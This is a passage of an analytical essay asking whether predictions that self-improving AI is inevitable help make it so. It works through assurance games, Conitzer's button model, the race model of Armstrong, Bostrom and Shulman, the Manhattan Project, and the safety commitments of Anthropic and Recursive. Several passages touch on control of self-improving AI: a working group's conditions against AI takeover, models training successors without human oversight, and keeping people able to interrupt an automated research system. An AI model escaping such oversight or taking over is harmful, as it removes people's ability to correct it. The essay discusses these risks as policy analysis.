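A simple game shows when the prediction can help to make itself true. Two companies each decide whether to build self-improving AI or hold back, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for your company. The other company faces the same numbers.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
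|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You build | 3 | 1 |

Suppose you think the other company is 60% likely to hold back. Holding back is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, and building is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so you hold back. Then a respected scientist tells you that somebody will build it anyway, and your estimate drops to 40%. Holding back is now worth 1.6 and building 1.8, so you build. The two choices are worth the same at 50%. If the other company hears the same claim and makes the same calculation, you both build and get 1 each instead of 4. The technology and what the companies want haven't changed, only their beliefs about each other.

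This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if the others do, but not otherwise. Even a party that doubts the forecast has reason to build if it thinks its rival believes the forecast, because it then expects the rival to build.

Restraint is more fragile when there are more companies. Suppose there are six, and holding back is worthwhile only if all of them do it. If you think each of the other five is 90% likely to hold back, and that they decide independently, the chance that all five do is about 59%, so you hold back. If you think each is 85% likely, the chance is about 44%, so you build. With only two companies, your confidence in your one rival would have to fall from 59% to 44% to have the same effect.

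Suppose the payoff for building alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the only company with self-improving AI would dominate the market for decades. At 60%, building is worth 3.4 and holding back 2.4. At 40%, they are worth 2.6 and 1.6. Building is worth one point more whatever a company believes about the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would still rather hold back and get 4 each than build and get 1 each, but neither will hold back voluntarily.

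Here the forecast does no harm, because you would have built anyway. Reassurance doesn't help, since a company that knows its rival will hold back can get 5 points by building. Only an enforceable agreement helps, and with these numbers any penalty of more than one point for building would be enough.

Whether the self-fulfilling objection works therefore depends on which game the companies are playing. Their public statements don't settle this. Several backed Amodei's proposed slowdown, but companies in either game prefer joint restraint to joint building. To tell the games apart, you would have to know what a company would do if it were sure all its rivals had stopped. One that feared losing control of its own system would probably stop too, while one that expected to manage the danger and win an enormous prize would carry on.

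That makes claims about the prize at least as important as claims about the rivals. If building alone is worth 3.5 instead of 3, the confidence a company needs that its rival won't build rises from 50% to two-thirds, so a company that is 60% confident now builds. Someone who says that the first to build self-improving AI will control the future raises the listener's estimate of that payoff, and may turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Clune's essay doesn't do this. He writes about curing diseases, which would benefit people whoever built the AI.

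People seem to respond to what they think a rival is doing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but the risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe choices were linked to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as to participants' attitudes to risk. The comparison with AI is loose, because participants who chose unsafe development put only themselves at risk, whereas a disaster with self-improving AI could also hurt people who had held back.

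### Conitzer's button

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer presents a more general version of the game. Two players each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement. Pressing it gives a player a benefit of 1 and gives the other player no benefit. Both players suffer the same expected damage *r* from each process, whoever started it.

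He first assumes that the damage adds up, so that two processes do 2*r* of damage. Pressing then gains a player 1 − *r* whatever the other player does. If *r* is below ½, both players are better off when both press than when neither does. If *r* is between ½ and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = ¾, for example, each player would rather press, but if both do, each ends up with −½ instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had pressed. If *r* is above 1, pressing hurts a player more than it helps, even if the other doesn't press, so no sensible player does it.

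Then he assumes that the damage isn't cumulative at all. Perhaps every such process would end humanity, or none would, and nobody knows which. Once the other player has pressed, pressing too adds no danger. With *r* = 1½, the payoffs are as follows.

| | The other doesn't press | The other presses |
|---|---|---|
| You don't press | 0 | −1½ |
| You press | −½ | −½ |

In the game Conitzer calls a stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, you should hold back if the other player holds back and press if the other player presses. Conitzer thinks this game is closer to the argument that the other side will do it anyway.

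His table implies that holding back is the better choice only if you think the chance that the other player will hold back is greater than 1/*r*. That threshold is two-thirds when *r* is 1½. If you think the danger is much greater, say *r* = 10, the threshold is only 10%, so a little discouragement won't change your mind. But in this model someone who is *certain* that the other player will press has no reason to hold back, however large *r* is, which is why the word "inevitable" is worse than "likely".

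That conclusion depends on the second process adding no danger. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between his two assumptions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the threshold at *r* = 1½ falls from two-thirds to one-third, and once *r* passes 2, holding back is better even if the other player is certain to press. So a believer in inevitability still has to show that another builder adds little danger.

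Clune mainly hopes that careful researchers can reduce the damage, but in Conitzer's model the damage is the same whoever presses the button. The model therefore tests a cruder argument than Clune's, in which you join only to get a share of the benefits. Clune also believes the benefits outweigh the risks. In Conitzer's terms, he thinks *r* is small, in which case both players should press and the forecast does no harm. His critics, who think *r* is large, can reply that his forecast may still influence people who share their view of the danger.

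Nobody knows what *r* is, as Conitzer stresses. In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group tried to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a better version of today's AI, others a system running its own robot factories, and others something people couldn't understand at all. People who expect such different outcomes can't agree on the size of *r* or on which game they are in.

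He also finds it odd that anybody in the assurance game would expect the other player to press, since the obvious thing to do is nothing. He compares the players to two people renting halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one candle will burn down both halves. He suggests that the tenants could have got used to lighting tiny candles safely, until one day the shops had only large ones. Out of habit, each still expects the other to light one. AI companies may similarly expect one another to press ahead because they always have, although the earlier steps were much less dangerous. An expectation based on habit is easier to change than one based on what a rival stands to gain.

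### The German bomb

The history of the atomic bomb shows what can happen to people who join a dangerous project because of a rival. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis had good reason to worry about what their former colleagues might do with it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one.

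In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies and were losing thousands of people a day on the Eastern Front. By the end of the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says they had done so "a long time before". He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

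Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, and he asked himself why they stayed. The explanation he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He counts all of these as scientists with a social conscience, and writes that most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

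The forecast that Germany would build an atomic bomb was wrong, but the broader forecast that somebody would build one came true, because people who feared a German bomb built one in the United States. They tested it in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. This is close to a self-fulfilling prediction, although it meets Biggs's test only in part. Without the fear of Germany, the Americans would probably have started later and spent less. But by 1944 the project no longer depended on that fear, and only Rotblat left the project when the fear went away.

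The original fear was not foolish. Biggs points out that people reasonably act on an uncertain rumour when wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly believing it. A depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses very little, while one who leaves them in a failing bank may lose everything. A needless bomb project was expensive, but Allied scientists thought it would be far worse if only Hitler had the bomb.

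Clune's rivals are also easier to see than Rotblat's. OpenAI has published its target date, whereas the Allies had to guess what the Germans were doing. So Rotblat's case doesn't show that Clune is wrong about his competitors, but it suggests why a specific reason for joining is useful. Rotblat had joined because of one particular rival, so he could tell when his reason had gone. A researcher who joins because they think self-improving AI is inevitable has no particular rival or date in mind, and it is hard to imagine any news that would lead them to leave. Even a specific reason may not help much once people have found other reasons to stay. Rotblat wrote 40 years later that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

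### Can one essay move a field?

Clune doesn't address the self-fulfilling objection in his essay, but an advocate has a strong reply. Large firms were already funding automated AI research before he wrote it. They watch one another's models and products, and it is hard to believe that any of them would cancel a training run because a scientist at a smaller company hadn't put a prediction on his website. If the firms would have built the technology anyway, the forecast describes their work without causing it.

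Biggs's evidence on banks helps the advocates. There is little evidence that runs often destroyed sound American banks, though they could force banks to suspend withdrawals. Studies of the 1930s found that the banks that failed had already been weaker than those that survived. Similarly, rumours may affect when self-improving AI arrives but not whether it does.

An advocate can add that the forecast might lead people to prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. Clune meant his 2019 warning to prompt precautions, and a scientist who believes the technology is coming shouldn't have to pretend otherwise.

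This is mostly right about a single essay, but less convincing about the forecast in general, because the large firms' spending may depend on what each expects the others to do. In a bank run, each depositor can truthfully say that the bank would have failed without his withdrawal, even though the withdrawals together caused the failure. Clune also has more influence than an ordinary depositor. Biggs lists deference to experts among the reasons why unfounded beliefs survive long enough to come true, and other researchers would trust few people more than Clune on self-improving AI. His essay is more likely to influence a few hundred of them than the boards of the largest companies, but a few hundred people matter in a field that relies on scarce specialists.

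Advocates could also be honest without the word "inevitable", by saying that somebody will probably build self-improving AI unless the leading companies and governments agree not to. They would be warning people just as clearly, without telling each company that restraint by the others is hopeless. Clune's rivals would still know that he has co-founded a company to build the technology, and in an assurance game that is better evidence about what others will do than anything he could write in an essay.

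## Does a careful newcomer make the race safer or faster?

Clune's company has added a competitor to the field, whatever his essay does to other people's expectations. People who worry about this usually describe a race in which being first is worth so much that competitors cut safety work to gain speed. The made-up calculation that compared joining with staying out assumed a figure for how much more dangerous a newcomer makes everyone else. A short game theory paper shows one way to work out that figure.

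### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability, *c*, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

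A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All the teams then face the same choice. To find the safety level they settle on, suppose every team has chosen *s* and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

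The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing adds *se*. The gain from the cut is therefore ε · *se*/μ.

But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so that *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

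s = μ / (n·e)

If the formula gives more than 1, everybody chooses full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2. Adding a third team lowers each team's choice to 1/3 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. This happens because the newcomer makes every team less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by being reckless.

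If *e* is only 0.3, the formula gives 1.67 for two teams and 1.11 for three, so they all choose full safety and the third team adds no danger. A fourth team would lower the safety level to 0.83. Each newcomer adds danger only once *n* times *e* exceeds μ.

A newcomer could still make the race safer by reducing enmity. If a third team somehow halved everybody's enmity from 1 to 0.5, safety would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 despite the extra competitor. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Clune has worked for OpenAI and advised Google DeepMind, so he may be better placed than most founders to build trust, though starting a rival company may make that harder.

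Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI companies, so the model shows how a newcomer could do harm but not how much harm Recursive does. It also assumes that one team wins everything and that cutting safety always saves time. OpenAI lost 11 days of training to its agents in September, so carelessness can also slow a team down. Most importantly, the model assumes that all teams draw their abilities from the same range, mind losing equally, and choose the same safety level. Clune's whole case is that a newcomer can be more careful than the others, and this version of the model rules that out.

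### A newcomer who never cuts corners

Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what a more careful newcomer would do, but their method extends to it. With μ and *e* still at 1, a third team that always chooses full safety joins two ordinary teams, which know this and adjust. The newcomer may also start with extra ability. The results are as follows.

| The third team | Ordinary teams' safety | Newcomer's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
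|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | 50% |
| Same as the others | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Always fully safe, no head start | 48% | 4% | 50% |
| Always fully safe, head start of 0.5 | 38% | 23% | 47% |
| Always fully safe, head start of 1 | 27% | 60% | 29% |

A perfectly careful newcomer with no head start leaves the risk almost unchanged. It hardly ever wins, because its competitors cut corners, and its arrival makes them cut slightly more. Adding another ordinary team would be far worse, so care does matter. But to make the race much safer than it would be without it, the newcomer must be well ahead of the others. A head start of 0.5, which is half the distance between the least and most able team possible, lowers the risk by three points.

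These figures come from the most hostile race the model allows, and real newcomers aren't perfectly safe. Still, the figures suggest why safety-minded founders talk so much about speed. Caution helps little in this kind of race without a lead, and the obvious way to get a lead is to move faster.

What the teams know about each other also matters. If each knows its own ability but not its rivals', only the less able teams take risks, and an extra team makes it less likely that one of them wins. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, where ability counts for much more than corner-cutting, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.9%. With μ = 1, a third team raises it from 56% to 62.5%. The first result is the paper's best support for somebody who wants to join, but it holds only where cutting corners adds little speed.

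If all teams know each other's abilities, the most able team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the next team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4. A newcomer 0.1 behind the leader reduces that to 0.1, unless the leader is sure the newcomer would never cut corners to overtake it. A newcomer 0.5 ahead of everybody raises it to 0.5. So a newcomer does the most harm by entering just behind the leader.

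### What a careful leader can do

The advocates' best reply is that a careful company in the lead can use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic has recently done some of this. On 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei compared recent progress to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said the company would drive at 90 and use the rest of the surplus to build the model in the right way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

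Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up, reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

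If so, Anthropic gave up a good part of any lead it had, which is what the advocates say a careful leader would do. That also shows how little lead a leader has to give up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the delay didn't obviously slow anybody else.

A company can also set an example. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but said it wouldn't release the full version because it feared misuse. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview recorded on the day of the announcement, Miles Brundage of OpenAI said the company was trying to establish an explicit norm of being open about withholding a model. His colleague Jack Clark compared this to a lawn mower manufacturer building its publicity around an oil leak. People outside the industry couldn't have set that example because they had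 no model to withhold.

A careful newcomer's example can also encourage others to build. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the commentator Liron Shapira argues that if a company as worried as Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti thinks that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but that doesn't weaken Shapira's point, because a sincere person's example is more persuasive than a cynic's.

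Builders can also tell governments what AI developments to expect. In 2019 Clark was spending perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to people in policy, who rarely heard a coherent account of them. He later co-founded Anthropic, which now does the same on a larger scale. In December 2026 its Asia-Pacific policy chief, Michael Sellitto, told a summit co-hosted by India's foreign ministry that models might train their successors without human oversight as early as 2027. He called this "extremely dangerous", according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

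Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the race model well, since a company will accept a short delay on its own but a longer one only if its rivals wait too.

But a builder who asks for rules has something to gain from them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that regulation aimed at the few laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. Regulation could have that effect even if the incumbents don't intend it. Nobody could accuse an academic who gave the same advice of protecting her market share, though she would have less inside knowledge.

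### When rivals can cooperate

If the danger comes from competition, the companies could agree to be careful together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, examine when that would work in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They define responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, backed by evidence most people would accept.

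In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make safe products. Askell and colleagues expect this pressure to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company that takes more care than the market demands may fall behind one that doesn't. So even if every company would prefer everyone to be careful, each may take less care than it would like.

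They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a feature of the game in which the two companies choose whether to build or hold back.

- The companies trust each other, so each thinks the other is likely to hold back.
- They all gain a lot if everybody cooperates.
- A company that cooperates while the others don't loses little.
- A company that cheats while the others cooperate gains little.
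- They all lose a lot if everybody cheats.

A newcomer adds one more party to trust. If it tells investors that the first to finish will have a compounding advantage, it also raises what everybody expects to gain by cheating. But a newcomer whose founders are frank about the danger may convince the others that the shared losses would be large. Clune's essay probably helps a little with this, though his company's announcements probably don't.

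Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. None of these requires a new competitor, though a company must be developing AI to take part in the joint research and submit to oversight.

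The researchers also note limits to the idea of a race. Companies that enter a market later can copy the front-runner and avoid its mistakes, and some economists argue that late movers do better more often than not. The contest may also be a continual effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. In that case a bigger lead gives the front-runner *less* reason to trade safety for speed, which supports the advocates' hope for a careful leader. The researchers add that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, and they do it only to study a bad case.

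### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as a careful newcomer. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI started that December as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

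Within about five years, some of OpenAI's staff had reached the same conclusion about OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reports that seven of them, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, left to start Anthropic, a company that more clearly put safety first. *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), in Brazil's Exame, adds that they disagreed with OpenAI about releasing and selling its models, among other things. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic calls its existence a "calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, so in eight years the plan to give Google one careful rival had produced three rivals.

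The argument that a careful newcomer should build the technology because others will build it less carefully has a problem when more than one person uses it. Every founder who thinks the existing companies are careless has the same reason to start another, including founders who will later think the newcomer is careless.

It is harder to say whether these companies sped up the field. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had already invented the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT uses, and had a chatbot that it had barely let the public use. Google announced Bard about ten weeks later. The timing is strong evidence that OpenAI brought forward the public release of chatbots, and probably the spending that followed. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI sped up the research, much of which Google had already done.

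Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of launching it. It released Claude the following March, after ChatGPT's launch. The episode supports both the inevitability argument's advocates, who can point out that one company's restraint stopped nothing, and its critics, who can point out that the restraint lasted until a rival moved. It also suggests that the careful company had little effect on the pace of the race at that stage.

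Since then Anthropic has become one of the companies that set the pace. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. It also affected norms, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishing safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's own. In February 2026, though, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development even if its competitors did not.

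A fair comparison would set the actual race against one without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster or more careful, or they might have lost the argument there. Some of Anthropic's investors would have backed another company, and OpenAI and Google would almost certainly have kept training larger models. It seems unlikely that a field with one fewer front-runner would have moved faster, and the advocates haven't explained how it could have moved more safely by any specific amount.

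### How fast is the careful company going?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gives the most direct evidence of how fast a safety-minded entrant now moves. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

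The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's overall judgement was a doubling, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

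Those figures depend on how the evaluators analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny says METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

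METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and the 80% estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several good reasons METR itself gave to be cautious about these numbers. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

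Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that developers train models specifically on problems that a program can mark right or wrong, so the models improve fastest on the kind of task that the index contains. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but couldn't tell when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. This is a reason to doubt that AI can soon do research alone, but it doesn't undermine the finding that AI speeds people up, which is mostly what Anthropic's staff described to METR.

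The larger difficulty is that redactions removed most of the key evidence from a report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the report had been redacted. It says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

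METR doesn't seem to have simply repeated what its host wanted to hear. According to ETV Bharat, it found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion.

Five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its safety policy's threshold on AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on models it expected to build, while its newest released model had probably not met the threshold, according to that model's safety document.

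METR's assessment doesn't show whether a careful newcomer speeds up the race, because it compared Anthropic with its own past, and a company can double its speed without changing anybody else's. METR did establish, as well as anyone outside the company could, that Anthropic's worry about self-improvement hasn't kept it from using AI to go faster.

### The Future of Life Institute's complaint

Just before Anthropic went public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, two Nobel laureates and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, also signed.

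In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement. He says its executives warn of extinction in public but tell investors in private that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. The institute contrasts Anthropic's 2023 warning about using AI in AI research with a leaked investor pitch from the same year that promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching".

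The contrast is real, but the institute overstates it in places. By 2026 the boast to investors was public. Anthropic says in its public share filing that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next, and Mint reports that the filing calls this a "virtuous cycle". Nothing the institute cites shows that Anthropic is guiltier than its rivals, since METR looked inside only one company. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, accuses Anthropic of "kickstarting" the pursuit of self-improvement, but Clune published his plan for AI-generating algorithms two years before Anthropic existed.

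Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National's request for comment, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and it doesn't seem to have answered the statement point by point. Amodei's remarks over the next two weeks come closest to a reply. On the day of the share sale, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. On 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the line should be. Five days later, Freedom Bunker reports, he called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model create the next one without people taking part.

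Anthropic and the institute disagree partly about where the danger starts. Amodei thinks people can use AI to speed up research and stop before AI runs the whole process. Aguirre wants the company to stop the drive now and to lobby for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Amodei has asked for a law that would slow the process down instead. The institute is right that a company has trouble stopping short of a limit it hasn't set, particularly while shareholders pay for the speed.

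Anthropic also doesn't use the strongest form of the inevitability claim. Its June 2026 *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company is trying to lead the race carefully while maintaining that people could still avoid finishing it.

### Recursive's first year

Recursive is aiming for something very close to what Amodei calls ill-advised, and describes its product as "recursive self-improving superintelligence".

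The company announced on 28 July 2026 that it had agreed to spend $410 million on Amazon's computers, equal to nearly two-thirds of the money it had when it came out of stealth. The announcement Amazon published is mostly about getting ahead. Socher says that the company's automated research system has already outperformed years of human optimisation and that "that advantage will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. He wants to make the system "the fastest at invention generation". An Amazon executive adds that self-improving AI creates a "compounding demand for compute".

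The evidence for the advantage is a set of records on three competitive benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. On one of the benchmarks, the system beat a record that people had been improving for two years. But training a small model efficiently is a long way from building a better successor to the largest models.

The announcement mentions safety only once, in a phrase about experiments on "how to safely improve itself". A press release about cloud computing is a poor place to look for a safety plan, and most companies boast in press releases. But investors and rivals read them too, and the claim in this one that a small lead in self-improvement will grow by itself raises, in Askell and colleagues' terms, the expected gain from not cooperating.

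If Socher is right about the compounding, Recursive could become a careful newcomer with a large head start. That is the only case in the extended race model where joining clearly lowers the risk. Otherwise, Recursive is another competitor without a large lead. One set of benchmark results and a cloud contract aren't enough to show whether he is right. Recursive is less than a year old, the big laboratories were automating their research before it existed, and none of them is known to have changed its plans because of it.

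## What have the advocates committed themselves to?

Clune's case for joining depends on his colleagues being more careful than the people who would otherwise build the technology. Outsiders can't measure that care directly, but they can read what the advocates have promised. The most informative promise is one that would still hold when it became hard to keep, because until then a careful company and a careless one may behave similarly.

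A binding commitment has a stated trigger, a required action, someone other than the promiser who checks, and a penalty for breaking it. For example, if an inspector finds that a lift's cables have worn past a set limit, the owner must take the lift out of service or risk prosecution. A lobby notice that the management takes lift safety seriously has none of these parts. The management may well mean it, but tenants can't tell from the notice what would make the management take the lift out of service.

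### What the texts promise

In 2019 Clune wrote that every scientist working on AI-generating algorithms "must take precautions" to make the research safe and give the resulting AI human values. He also wanted them to stay in constant contact with safety researchers and, ideally, to do safety research themselves. He named no particular precaution and no result that should make anyone stop, which is understandable given that the field hardly existed. But he had just described a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes to find a new intelligence, and he could have added a rule about which experiments should not run unattended overnight.

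A year later Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that they could offer "few confident recommendations", because the problem was complex and few people had studied it. They proposed experiments instead. One would test whether a search can discover many new behaviours without ever trying a forbidden one, such as driving a simulated robot into a wall. Another would copy a running search, continue each copy with different random numbers and measure how far the copies drift apart. The three researchers didn't propose a rule based on the results, such as never letting a search that can't avoid the wall in simulation control a real robot.

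In his 2026 essay, Clune promises that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment" and scale up those efforts "as needed". The founders would decide when more is needed. Prioritizing safety matters only when safety conflicts with another goal, for example when a test result looks bad and a rival is about to announce a better system. Clune doesn't explain what the company would do then.

The company's own statements are no more specific. On its home page in May 2026, Recursive promised to prioritise safety "throughout". In July, Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS* (2026) gave no figure for how much of the computing would go to safety research. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, an investor in the company, credits the founders with a "commitment to safety" but doesn't specify what they have committed to.

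Recursive made its most specific promise in October, when it released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026), the company says another AI system, the Eureka Machine, did almost all of the design. The Eureka Machine proposes research ideas, carries them out, tests them and chooses what to try next without constant supervision. Socher wants it to reach full recursive self-improvement, but always overseen by people who can interrupt it. He also said that fears about the technique belonged more to science fiction than to real risk.

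The power to interrupt a self-improving system is worth having, and some systems might not leave people with it. But Socher doesn't say when anyone would have to use it, and the people able to use it would presumably work for him. He and Clune also seem to disagree about how serious the danger is, since Clune has lost sleep over it. No rule they have published would settle a disagreement between them about a strange result.

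| Text | Trigger | Required action | Outside check | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clune's 2019 paper | None | Unspecified "precautions" | None | None |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | None | None, only proposed experiments | None | None |
| Clune's 2026 essay | "As needed" | Prioritise safety and scale it up | None | None |
| Recursive's home page, May 2026 | None | Prioritise safety | None | None |
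| Socher on the Eureka Machine, October 2026 | None | Keep people able to interrupt it | None | None |

The table leaves out the damage to reputation that anyone risks by breaking a public promise. Vague promises reduce even that risk, because it is hard to show that somebody has broken them.

None of these statements from May to October 2026 contains a safety framework, a condition for stopping or the name of an outside evaluator. A safety framework is a document in which a company lists dangerous abilities and what it will do if its AI acquires them. Recursive was less than a year old and may have internal rules that it hasn't published. Anthropic took more than two years to publish its first framework and OpenAI took eight, but they had little to copy. Recursive could have adapted their frameworks in a few weeks.

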